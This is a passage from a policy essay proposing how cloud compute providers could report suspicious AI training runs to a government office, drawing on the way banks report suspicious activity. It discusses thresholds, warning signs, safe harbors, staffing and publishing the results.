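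Lawful developers would have to reveal the size and timing of their projects to the government, and foreign spies would want to read the collected records. Evaders would also learn from the threshold how much computing power they can use without attracting attention. The new export rule is meant to prevent splitting by adding together the computing power of "linked data centers". Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two providers find out which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Neither method would catch two shell companies that share no name, owner or payment account on record.

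A rule that does call for suspicion could name the warning signs. The export rule uses the location of the headquarters of the customer or its parent company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* contained a similar warning sign for cloud companies, about helping to train certain advanced models for customers based outside a list of approved countries. The government never enforced that rule and has now formally rescinded it. A provider can check warning signs like these without guessing at anyone's motives, so two providers with the same customer should reach the same answer.

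But a list leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee. A test based on where a customer is headquartered would miss a domestic group with dangerous plans and flag many harmless foreign businesses. The export rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks, so a customer could hide a training run by claiming to be building such a system. Takáts thought the vagueness of the banks' rule served a purpose, because it keeps launderers guessing and forces banks to keep learning. A government could get some of this benefit by also accepting voluntary reports of anything odd and legally protecting those who file them. This route should attract few defensive reports as long as nobody could be punished for not using it.

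Penalties for honest misses should be moderate. Takáts proposed a "safe harbor", under which supervisors would promise not to fine a bank for a certain period if it had a good reporting record. A compute provider could earn the same promise by keeping its records, checking for the named warning signs and passing the regulator's tests. The promise would probably have little effect unless it also limited lawsuits, which would leave victims of a disaster with less compensation. Some providers would do only what the safe harbor required. The safe harbor would also be politically fragile, because few legislators would want to defend a rule that excused the company whose chips had made a disaster possible.

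The receiving office would need people who understand how developers train models. Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department because no established body polices access to cloud computing. A dozen experts at $300,000 each would cost $3.6 million a year, about 2% of FinCEN's budget, and in the example they could handle the reports even if providers were cautious. Hiring them may be harder than paying for them, because most people with the right experience work for the companies the office would oversee. Those who join may also expect to return to those companies. Egan and Heim suggested bringing in academic researchers and regulators from other countries to reduce the risk that industry would come to control the office.

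With few reports, officials could also give feedback on each one, which is impractical for FinCEN. A law on training runs could set a deadline, such as 60 days, for telling the provider whether officials had found an innocent explanation, found a problem or reached no conclusion. The office would have to send about one answer every two weeks if it received 27 reports a year, about five a week if it received 250, and nearly a thousand a week if it received 50,000.

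A deadline has its own risks. Officials in a hurry may accept a weak explanation, and the provider may then treat similar customers as safe. If officials tell the provider they have found a problem, the customer could also find out, particularly if the provider suddenly changes how it treats the account. The law would need to let officials delay an answer during a live investigation, but only for a fixed period, which they would have to justify renewing. Without that limit, the exception could leave officials with no real duty to answer, as it nearly does with banks.

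The office should also publish what came of the reports. Each year it could give the number of reports by type of trigger, the share with an innocent explanation, the number that led to action, the results of its test purchases, and any dangerous runs that providers had missed. Outsiders could then see which triggers were worth keeping, which nobody can do with SARs. But with only 27 reports from a handful of companies, even totals might reveal a customer or show evaders which tricks had worked, so the office would have to combine categories or publish after a delay.

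Published results could also slow the extension of the reporting duty to more training runs. Congress could require the office, before lowering a threshold, to show how many more reports would follow and whether it had the staff to examine them. But because training methods improve quickly, a year-long review could leave the threshold too high for the models then in training. Lawmakers would have to weigh that danger against the risk of collecting more reports than the office could read.
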